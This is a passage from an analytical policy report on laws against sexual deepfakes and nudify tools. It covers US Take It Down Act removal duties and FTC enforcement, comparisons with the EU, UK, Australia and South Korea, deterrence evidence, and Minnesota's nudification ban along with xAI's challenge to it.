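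X now has a separate form for requests under the act. On its help page, *US Take It Down Act*, X promises to remove validly reported content within 48 hours and tell people the outcome, and it accepts reports from people without an account. In the 2024 audit, X did not reply to any of the nudity reports. Repeating that audit would show whether X keeps its promises, but this would be harder to do ethically because each request now needs a signed statement under a federal law. Researchers could instead ask victims already working with a helpline for permission to record when they submitted each request and when the image disappeared.

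In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent letters to 15 companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Apple, Reddit, TikTok and X, reminding them of the duty (FTC, 2026). It also opened a website where people can complain about platforms that have no removal process or ignore a valid request. On 20 May it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that seemed to have no removal process, and gave them 48 hours to get in touch.

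The FTC didn't publish the recipients' names, but the file name of the published letter includes the word "nudify", so at least some of them were probably nudify services. A removal duty is poorly suited to these services unless they keep a public gallery of their users' results. If a service sends each picture only to the user who ordered it, the victim may have nothing online to report, and a removal process wouldn't stop the service from making the pictures.

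In September, the FTC again asked people to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). As of early December, it doesn't appear to have sued any platform under Section 3. The closest case, which the FTC (2026) announced in October, is against a business selling help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The agency accuses the business of misleading customers into believing it would identify and stop the blackmailers, and a federal court has temporarily halted its activities.

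Six months without a lawsuit is not long for a new law, and the threat of one may be enough to make large companies comply. The lack of lawsuits is a bigger concern with small sites, which may conclude that ignoring a warning letter has no consequences.

The number of complaints wouldn't be a good measure of compliance either. Few complaints could mean that platforms are obeying the law, or that victims haven't heard of the complaint site. One early result is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Cuevas and Ribeiro found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. But a removal duty is aimed more at hosts than at makers, so activity on those forums could continue even if mainstream platforms were removing every reported picture on time.

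### Removal duties in other countries

The EU, the UK and Australia all require platforms to remove synthetic intimate images, but they differ in who makes the demand and how long the platform has to comply.

| Law | Who can start the process | Deadline | What the person who posted it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone acting for her | 48 hours after a valid request | The act gives no right to object |
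| US, DMCA | The copyright owner | Promptly | Send a counter-notice |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Anyone | No fixed time | Get reasons, and appeal to larger platforms |
| UK, Online Safety Act 2023 | Anyone, by reporting to the platform | "Swiftly" | Complain to the platform |
| Australia, Online Safety Act 2021 | The regulator, usually after a complaint | 24 hours after a formal notice, unless the regulator allows longer | Seek a review |

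The European law covers every kind of illegal content, so it doesn't set a single deadline. A sufficiently detailed notice counts as informing the platform, which can lose its protection from liability if it then does nothing. The European Commission can also fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for violations. In early 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over the risks from Grok's sexual images, according to Fontana and colleagues. Such an investigation can cover the design of a company's whole service, which individual removal requests can't, but it is far too slow to help anyone whose picture is online today.

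The British act also relies on the platform's systems as a whole, and as passed it set no deadline in hours for removing content. In February 2026 the government said it would add a 48-hour limit for intimate images.

In Australia, a victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, a public regulator, which can send a removal notice to the platform, the company hosting the site, or the person who posted the picture. This takes some of the work off the victim, and a platform is likely to take a regulator more seriously than an individual. An official also reviews the complaint before anyone has to remove anything, which should reduce false claims. However, the 24-hour deadline starts only when the regulator sends the notice, so the total time depends on its staff and workload. Australia's removal rate cannot be compared directly with an American platform's, because the regulator chooses which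 complaints to pursue and often begins with an informal request.

### Whether 48 hours is fast enough

Views of a new post tend to come early. In their audit of X, Qiwei and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after about 17 hours. Neither figure comes from intimate images, and a picture passed around one school could spread quite differently.

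The benefit of a 48-hour limit depends heavily on how quickly people stop viewing the image. Suppose the rate of new views halves every 12 hours. After 48 hours, about 6% of all views are still to come, so removing the image then prevents very few. If the rate halves once a week, 82% are still to come. The legal deadline runs from the removal request, so a victim who takes a day to learn about the image could wait 72 hours after it was posted. By then, 1.6% of views would remain in the first case and 74% in the second.

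Counting views probably makes removal look less useful than it is, because some viewers matter more than others. An employer who searches for a woman's name two years later may do her more damage than a thousand strangers on the first night. In *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019), Facebook reported that victims suffer more damage the longer an image stays online. But counting views also ignores saved copies. The woman whose photograph spent two weeks on Tumblr said that people had shared and downloaded it so often that "there was no coming back from that".

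Platforms could hide a reported picture at once and review it afterwards, as she wanted. That would stop the early views, but it would also let anyone hide a lawful picture until the review ended, just by reporting it.

### Objections to removal duties

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". The deadline is short, the fines are large, and the act protects platforms that wrongly remove a picture in good faith. A rough calculation supports her view. If only one doubtful request in 100 is valid, and the FTC fines the platform for one in ten valid requests it ignores, leaving the picture up would cost up to $53 per doubtful request on average. That is probably more than most platforms earn from a single post.

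There is some evidence that platforms do behave this way. In the audit of X, the platform accepted all 25 copyright claims, even though they came from invented women with randomly generated addresses. Qiwei and colleagues report that Tumblr removed all nude content in response to a 2018 law that made platforms liable for helping sex traffickers. The woman whose photograph had spread from Tumblr had tried for years to get it removed, and Tumblr's ban finally took it down. But the ban also removed pictures that sex workers and others had chosen to post of themselves. The woman herself later described being able to send a partner intimate messages again as a sign that she had healed.

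Pfefferkorn is particularly worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was. The act covers only intimate images of an identifiable person, so a request to remove ordinary criticism would be invalid, but a platform with thousands of requests and two days to answer them may not check each one carefully. Performers are more vulnerable to false reports than politicians, since their pictures are intimate and a malicious request against them would look valid.

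Unlike the Take It Down Act, the DMCA lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice, and people who knowingly make false claims can be liable for damages. The copyright process reveals the claimant's identity to the poster, so copying the counter-notice unchanged would be a mistake. A platform could instead pass on the objection without naming anyone and keep the picture hidden until it decided. An offender could still prolong the dispute, but he would gain little while the picture was hidden. Penalties for knowingly false requests also seem worth adding, provided that they don't frighten victims who make honest mistakes.

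The act is harder to apply to encrypted messaging. Its definition of a platform includes messages, and Orrick expects the authorities to treat messaging services as covered. Critics fear that services with end-to-end encryption would have to scan messages on people's phones or weaken the encryption to comply. But a service has to act only after it gets a request with enough information to find the picture, and it could reasonably argue that it can't be expected to find copies it can't see. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the FTC interprets "reasonable efforts". Whatever the FTC decides, the act may do little about pictures in private chats, because a victim who can't get into the chat can't tell the service where the picture is.

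Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to go easier on companies close to the administration, particularly X, than on others. Only the FTC can enforce Section 3, so a victim can't sue the platform herself if the agency does nothing. The FTC has brought no cases so far, so there is no pattern of enforcement to judge. It sent X the same reminder as the other large companies in May, but a reminder takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of equal treatment. The FTC could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing, for each platform, how many complaints it received and what it did about them.

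## Criminal and civil liability for makers and sharers

Removing a picture does not punish the person who made or posted it. Criminal law can, but countries differ on which acts are crimes. South Korea punishes people who make, share, keep or watch sexual deepfakes. England and Wales punish making and sharing them, while US federal law punishes only publishing and threats to publish.

| Law | Making | Sharing | Possessing or viewing | Maximum prison term | In force |
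|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | No | Yes, if it counts as publishing | No | 2 years (adult shown), 3 years (minor shown) | 19 May 2025 |
| England and Wales, images of adults | Yes | Yes | No | 6 months for making; 6 months for sharing, or 2 years if the offender wanted to cause distress or get sexual gratification | Sharing: January 2024; making: February 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 years for making or sharing, 3 years for possessing or viewing | October 2024, in its present form |
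| EU directive on violence against women | Only if the maker then publishes the image | Yes, if public and likely to cause serious harm | No | Each country's maximum must be at least 1 year | Countries have until June 2027 to comply |

### What prosecutors have to prove

Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), prosecutors in a case about a sexual deepfake of an adult must show that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent
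- a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm

If the person shown is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

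The second requirement fits this abuse poorly, because even a crude fake can humiliate someone. Peter Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, reports that the first woman to complain about James Strahler could tell that his videos of her were fake because they looked glossy and the body wasn't like hers. Strahler pleaded guilty, so his case didn't settle how realistic a fake has to be.

The act also doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message isn't publishing it. Courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Several of the Australian offenders shared their deepfakes in one-to-one direct messages.

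State laws fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. According to Beck, almost every state had some law on deepfakes before the federal act, but 404 Media reports that Ohio, where Strahler lived, still has no law specifically on them.

The English offence of making a sexual deepfake is simpler. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally made the image without the consent of the person shown, or a reasonable belief that they had it. They don't have to prove a motive or that anyone else saw the image. Asking someone else to make one is a separate offence, which could apply to people who post requests on forums.

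South Korea used to punish making a sexual deepfake only if the maker intended to distribute it, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Legislators removed that condition in autumn 2024, so makers can no longer avoid punishment by saying the images were for personal use.

The EU directive sets a minimum that countries can exceed. It covers manipulated images that make someone appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities". On a strict reading, this excludes a fake nude of a woman who is just standing there, and therefore much of what nudify tools produce.

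### Limits under the US Constitution

An American law against possessing sexual deepfakes would have to comply with the First Amendment. The latest ruling in this area concerns images of children who don't exist. Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor.

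On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, agreed with the trial judge that the possession charge was unconstitutional. The other three charges still stand. The opinion, reproduced in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), relies on four Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969): a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home.
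- *New York v. Ferber* (1982): states can ban the sale of sexual images of real children even if they aren't obscene, because producing them involves abuse and circulating them adds to the harm.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990): for similar reasons, states can ban possession of such images, even at home.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002): those reasons don't extend to computer-generated images that involve no real child.

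The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, so the court applied *Stanley* rather than *Osborne*. The government argued that abusers could use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that realistic fakes make it hard to prove a real child was abused. The court said the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The court had "some misgivings" about applying that decision to today's technology, and two of its three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance.

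The ruling doesn't protect distribution or pictures that use a real child's face. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that such altered pictures affect real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Prosecutors are still bringing these cases. Thrasher (2026), in *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI*, reports that a 67-year-old Pennsylvania man has admitted in federal court to making abuse images with the faces of four real children.

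People who download obscene images of invented children can still be at risk. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of minors. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The two rulings don't directly conflict, because one concerns receiving and the other possessing, but anyone who downloads an image receives it before possessing it.

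*Anderegg* leaves open whether a ban on possessing sexual deepfakes of real adults would be constitutional. Supporters could argue, as Ohio did in *Osborne*, that the ban protects an actual person. Opponents could reply that the *Osborne* exception depends on the sexual abuse of children, and that *Stanley* protects everything else an adult looks at in private. The supporters' argument seems stronger for an image that has been shared than for one its maker kept private.

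### From report to punishment in South Korea

South Korea has the most complete police figures on sexual deepfakes. The first column of the table combines figures from The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) and The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. The second column comes from Moon (2025), *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*.

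| Stage | January to late October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences reported | 964 | 1,827 |
| Cases in which police caught a suspect | not given | 1,462 |
| Suspects | 506 | 1,438 |
| Suspects held in custody | 23 | 72 |

Police caught someone in 80% of the cases in the second period, up from 48% in 2023, according to NPR. The 2023 rate was lower than the rate for other digital sex crimes, but that gap seems to have closed. For online sex crimes of all kinds, the Korea Herald lists 4,413 reported cases and 3,411 solved cases in the second period, or 77%.

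Press reports of these figures don't always agree. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) gives 1,553 deepfake offences for the same crackdown and describes them as 35.2% of the cybersex crimes police detected, but they are 35.2% of the 4,413 reported. The larger figure of 1,827 probably includes deepfakes of children that police also file under another heading.

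About one in five reported cases still had no suspect, partly because the evidence is often abroad. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms. This figure reflects the work these cases take, but it does not include how many requests the companies answered.

Police detained only about 5% of suspects, but courts can convict people who were never detained, so the police figures don't show how many were punished. NPR cites an analysis by the broadcaster MBC, which found that about half of the offenders who went to trial received suspended sentences. That was before the 2024 changes, so sentencing may have become harsher since.

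### Britain and the United States

Nobody appears to publish a similar series for sexual deepfakes in England and Wales. The charity Refuge obtained figures from 24 police forces on intimate image abuse in general, and the drop is much steeper. Those forces recorded nearly 14,000 offences between January 2019 and July 2022, and about 4% led to a charge or summons.

Figures on the newer offence of making a deepfake will take time. Greater Manchester Police's *Deepfake incidents since June 2025* (2026) is a response to a request for the number of such cases since the law passed and their outcomes at each stage. But the offence wasn't in force when the law passed, and it doesn't cover images made before February 2026.

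By July 2026, Beck had found three people charged under the US Take It Down Act. The second and third are Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, who are both presumed innocent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50.

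These defendants are unusually prolific, and at least one seems to have been careless. The FBI reportedly identified Shannon by comparing driving licence records with the profile picture on his account. Someone who sends one fake to three friends leaves the police much less evidence, and the victim may never learn about the fake.

Prosecutors can also use the act against websites. In June, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Seizes Domain Names* that the authorities had taken over sites that published fake nudes of famous women. Beck reports that Italian authorities had alerted the Americans and that French police arrested a man accused of helping to run the sites.

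Local police often get these cases first, and many have little experience with them. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, told Michigan Public that some people, including officers, still expect edited photographs to be obvious fakes and underestimate how real the new ones look.

### Suing the offender

A civil claim has some advantages over a prosecution. The victim decides whether to bring it, and she only has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. But she has to identify the offender and pay a lawyer, and she may recover little if he has no money.

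American victims of image-based abuse have been able to sue in federal court since 2022, for actual damages or a fixed sum of $150,000. The Congressional Research Service says it isn't settled whether this right covers deepfakes. The Take It Down Act makes the question harder because its criminal part has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries". A court could infer that the 2022 law excludes digital forgeries because it mentions only intimate visual depictions. But the Take It Down Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which supports reading the 2022 law to cover deepfakes.

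The DEFIANCE Act would give people shown in sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law by early December. Some states already allow such claims.

Victims may collect little of even a very large award, partly because many offenders are teenagers with no assets. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted real intimate pictures of her, but her lawyer said she was unlikely to collect it. No public source seems to track how much victims of sexual deepfakes have won or collected from individual offenders.

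Restitution may be a better route in some cases. The Take It Down Act requires courts to order convicted publishers to compensate victims, so victims don't need to sue. Restitution still depends on a conviction and on the offender's ability to pay. In Australia, the regulator can sue instead of the victim. In 2025 a court there ordered a man who had posted deepfakes of prominent women to pay a A$343,500 penalty, which goes to the state rather than to the women.

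### Whether the threat of punishment deters people

According to deterrence theory, people are less likely to commit a crime when they expect punishment to be likely, severe and quick. In the simplest version, deterrence depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of two years in prison gives an expected sentence of about seven days, and doubling either the probability or the sentence length raises that to about 15 days.

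Raising the maximum sentence for sexual deepfakes will probably achieve less than catching more offenders. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much better evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters people than that longer sentences do. This may be because people give little weight to a third or fourth year in prison that may never come.

People who publish sexual deepfakes in the US face a tiny risk of federal prosecution. If one in 100 of the 2.6% of American adults who admit to offending had published a sexual deepfake since May 2025, there would be nearly 70,000 offenders, compared with three known federal defendants. Counting state prosecutions would raise the risk, but probably not by much.

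Penalties also deter people only if they know about the risk. Senator Amy Klobuchar says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction* that Strahler's conviction "sends a clear message", but probably few potential offenders heard it, since few people in the British police survey knew the law.

South Korea should be a better test, because the chance of getting caught rose sharply, but we can't tell from the number of reported cases whether offending fell. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* says people reported 1.85 cases a day before the police crackdown began in late August 2024 and 12.66 a day in its first four weeks. The crackdown can't plausibly have caused a sevenfold rise in offending. People were reporting more of it, including older cases.

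The daily average later peaked at 17.57, and police credited their arrests when it fell. The following year's 1,827 offences average about five a day, well below the peak but nearly three times the rate before the crackdown. Arrests may have helped, but public attention was also fading, and ABC News reports that many girls and women had removed their pictures from social media. The new law also made possession and viewing crimes, so police had more kinds of offence to count. Likewise, Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports that the number of digital sex crimes police detected rose 50.1%, from 2,273 to 3,411, which reflects police work as much as crime.

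### What a fair test would need

Umbach and colleagues concluded from their ten-country survey that laws against sexual deepfakes are inadequate to deter people, because respondents in countries with such laws still reported offending. The survey can't support this conclusion, since a law can deter some people even if others still offend. Measuring the effect of a law requires estimating how many more people would have offended without it.

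Comparing victimisation rates between countries doesn't show how much laws reduce abuse. Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had no legal protection in 2023. Australia and South Korea had laws but also the highest rates, probably because countries with a bigger problem legislate sooner and publicity about a law helps people recognise what happened to them. The survey also asked about everything since the age of 18, so its rates would include incidents from before a law existed.

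The before-and-after surveys that would test other safeguards would also test a new law, with a similar place without one for comparison. If the yearly rate falls from 2.0% to 1.4% in the place with the new law and from 2.0% to 1.7% in the other, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, the difference between the two declines, rather than the full 0.6. This assumes that the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend, so researchers should have several years of earlier data to check it.

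Adding the second place makes the study nearly five times as large. To detect a law that halved a yearly rate of 2.2%, researchers would need about 4,900 people in each of four samples, or nearly 20,000 in all. The US states would have made good comparisons because they passed their laws at different times, but nobody seems to have run the same survey in them each year. The EU directive offers another chance, since countries will probably comply at different times before June 2027, but the first surveys would have to start now.

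### Warning messages

There is better experimental evidence on warnings than on laws. Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and colleagues advertised a fake site for "barely legal" pornography to visitors to a men's fitness site. They first showed a warning to a random selection of those who clicked the ad. About three quarters of the people who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those warned that the police could trace them.

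A second experiment by Prichard's group, closer to this subject, used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual pictures of women. About 60% of the men who saw no warning went on towards the site, compared with a little over 40% of those who saw one.

Pornhub ran a large-scale trial of warnings in the UK, showing a message and a chatbot to people who searched for child abuse material. In an evaluation published in 2024, 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning included no further search of that kind, and such searches fell over the 18 months of the trial. However, the trial had no control group, and some people may have typed the search terms by accident or continued searching on another site.

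These results probably apply more to people who are curious or joking than to those with a grudge. Search engines, app stores and hosted generators could display the warning, but operators of nudify sites have no reason to deter their customers, and nobody can show it to someone running a model on his own computer.

A search engine would also be a good place for a trial. It could show a warning to a random half of the people who search for nudify tools, then count how many in each half search for another one.

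### Prosecuting teenagers

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the law to October 2023, when classmates used nudify tools on two high school students' social media photographs. The three known federal defendants, however, are all adults.

In South Korea, most deepfake suspects are teenagers. In the 2024 figures, 411 of the 506 suspects were teenagers, and 78 of those were too young for criminal punishment. The following year, teenagers made up 61.8% of suspects, according to the Korea Herald.

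Faranda-Diedrich thinks schools should call the police at once, because a fake nude of a 15-year-old is child pornography and no school would hesitate to report a real one. That would at least preserve evidence and show the victim that adults take her seriously. The objection is that legislators wrote child pornography laws with adult abusers in mind. An 18-year-old who shares such a picture could face years in federal prison, and victims may be less willing to report a classmate if they think doing so will ruin his life.

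Fear of punishment may also affect teenagers differently. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for Gyeonggi province, links offenders' motives to a spreading culture of enjoying the forbidden. If this is right, a severe law could make the offence more appealing to a few teenagers.

If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, a quick and fairly mild response to every known case should deter teenagers better than a rare prison sentence. Schools can act faster than courts, and they can separate the victim from the offender. The Asia Business Daily reported in July 2026 that police had sent prosecutors the file of a student accused of making and distributing deepfakes of three female classmates, and that the school violence committee had ordered the student to move to another school.

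## Bans and pressure on nudify tools and their suppliers

Each prosecution stops at most one offender. A nudify service can have hundreds of thousands of customers, so closing it could stop many people at once, including some the police would never have found. Minnesota's lawyers compare laws against sharing nudified images to setting out buckets in a flooding room, and a ban on the tools to stopping the leak (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). The comparison holds only if services can't easily replace the suppliers they lose and their customers don't find another tool.

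### What a nudify service depends on

In 2025 Cassidy Gibson and colleagues published the first systematic audit of nudification businesses, covering 20 websites. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, the sites' features ranged from undressing the person in a photograph to showing her in sexual positions. The sites accepted credit cards and cryptocurrency.

A nudify service needs a model, a web host, a sign-in system, a payment system, and a way for new customers to find it, usually through advertisements, search engines or app stores. Most of the suppliers are ordinary businesses with reputations to protect. Indicator analysed 85 nudify sites in July 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. Amazon and Cloudflare could therefore have disrupted 73% of the sites by refusing to serve them.

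How long the disruption lasted would depend on which supplier withdrew its service. An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws it. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address and a password instead. A site that loses its host can choose from many others, some in countries where the authorities ignore complaints. Card payments look like the best target, because a few networks handle most cards and merely curious customers may not bother to buy cryptocurrency.

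Two examples of pressure from suppliers date from May 2025. Civitai banned models of real people, partly because payment companies were pressing it to. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, closed and told visitors that a critical service provider had permanently stopped serving it. The notice also mentioned lost data, so the provider's decision may not have been the only cause. Both sites depended on a large collection of material in one place. A nudify site stores little that its operator couldn't copy to a new address, so it would probably return sooner after losing a supplier.

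### Advertisements and app stores

Nudify services have advertised openly on mainstream social media. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN told Minnesota's legislators about the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want". Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, counted more than 8,000 advertisements for a single group of nudify apps on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. He estimated that about 90% of the group's web traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. If that estimate is right, Meta alone could have cut off most of the group's new customers.

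In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company it held responsible for the advertisements, to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. According to Meta, the company had repeatedly got around Meta's advertisement review. The lawsuit covers only one advertiser, and suing is a slow way to stop an advertiser that can open new accounts. A regular independent count of nudify advertisements, using the same search terms each time, would be a better test of Meta's efforts.

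App stores are a more concentrated target because Apple and Google control nearly all downloads to phones. Jessica Hanson, who sponsored Minnesota's bill, said in February 2026 that nudify apps were available in nearly every app store. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported that 135 such apps were available to an account registered to a 13-year-old. It put their combined downloads at 5.5 billion and revenue at $3.9 billion.

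Those totals almost certainly include general-purpose apps that can also nudify photographs. The apps average about 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue each. Indicator estimated that its 85 dedicated sites together earned at most $36 million a year, less than a hundredth of the app total. The downloads and revenue therefore can't show how many people nudify photographs or what they pay for it. The number of apps is more useful, because it shows that a child could still get many of them despite the stores' review processes and age limits. Repeating the same test every few months would show whether the stores had improved.

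### San Francisco's lawsuit against site operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people and companies behind 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The sites received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Chiu's office later said ten of them had closed or become unavailable in California, and one operator agreed to pay $100,000.

Ten sites out of 16 is a real result, though a site that only blocks Californians can still make images of them for customers elsewhere. The $100,000 payment was small, roughly three months' revenue for the average nudify site at the top of Indicator's estimate, which is about $420,000 a year. The traffic figures do not show whether fewer people used such sites afterwards, because they cover two different lists of sites and the second list is shorter. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and Indicator counted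 just over 10 million for ten leading sites in October 2025.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first American state to ban the tools themselves. The Minnesota Legislature passed *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (usually called HF 1606) by 197 votes to one, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. It also bans advertising or promoting any service that does either.

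A picture counts as nudified if it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original picture didn't show, and is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part is hers. The realism requirement resembles the one in the Take It Down Act and has the same weakness. The law applies regardless of consent, so it covers even a picture that a woman makes of herself.

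The ban exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", which the law defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This protects conventional photo editors. It may also protect sites that host open-weight models if a court decides that running such a model takes enough skill, but that argument weakens as the software becomes easier to use.

The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 100 nudified pictures could cost a company $50 million. The money funds services for crime victims. People shown in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

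HF 1606 makes a company strictly liable, even if it didn't know about the picture and had tried to prevent it. Texas and the EU chose narrower rules. Levy and Ortutay (2026) describe the Texas law in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology*.

| | Minnesota | Texas | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company is liable | Whenever a user manages to nudify a picture | If it knew the person had not consented, or doesn't remove the picture promptly when told | If the system is made for the purpose or lacks reasonable safeguards, or if the company uses a system for the purpose |
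| Whether good safeguards protect it | No | Partly, since they help to show that it didn't know | Yes, unless the system is made for the purpose |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, plus damages | Damages, and possibly criminal penalties | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

A strict rule gives a company a reason to keep improving its filters, but also a reason to switch off harmless features. If one edit in 100,000 breaks the law despite good filters, and the state proves one violation in 100, the expected penalty is five cents for every edit, lawful or not. That is a lot for a service that offers edits free or for a few cents, and the company could reasonably stop offering edits of people in Minnesota.

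### What xAI changed in Grok

xAI told the court that it had changed Grok for users in Minnesota. As Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports, the company said it had disabled the ability to nudify there and set up restrictions specific to the state. It also said that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%.

This is the clearest case of a ban changing a product. It is also somewhat embarrassing for xAI, whose rules already forbade users everywhere to nudify real people. If its safeguards had fully enforced those rules, xAI would have had nothing to disable in one state.

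The 10% increase is weak evidence about abuse, however. If Grok had been blocking 5% of Minnesotans' edits, a 10% increase would bring that to 5.5%. The extra blocked prompts could have been attempts to undress classmates or to make swimwear advertisements. Nobody outside the company has tested Grok with the same prompts in Minnesota and a neighbouring state, though this would have been easy in August and September.

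### The lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026 and asked two days later for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the whole length of the case.

The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay. The governor had signed the law on 7 May, and Frank wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification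 app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a summary of the court record.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. But on 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, granted the injunction that he had refused (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The law had been in force for two months.

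The appeals court's one-sentence order pausing Minnesota's ban gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success when they decide whether to grant a pause, so the order is some evidence that the judges took xAI's argument seriously, but it isn't a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The appeal was still undecided in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it may settle what an AI company has to know or intend before a state can hold it liable.

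The order may not protect everyone. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had originally asked the court only to stop enforcement against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. Nudify sites outside the case may still be at risk, and victims may still be able to sue. In practice, a small site's lawyers would probably point to the order, and a victim's lawyer might prefer to wait for the appeal.

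### The First Amendment arguments

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes of real people without their consent. The two sides disagree about whether this law restricts speech at all, and if so whether it restricts too much.

Minnesota argues that Grok's image generator is a tool, that providing a tool isn't speech, and that any speech belongs to the users. It borrows an earlier case's point that selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops isn't the same as reading the books. xAI relies on a rule that lets a company challenge a law for restricting other people's protected speech. Minnesota argues that xAI can't defend the rights of users who nudify people, because it bans them and has sued at least one. That objection seems weaker for customers who want something lawful, such as a swimwear advertisement, because xAI has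 reason to want their business.

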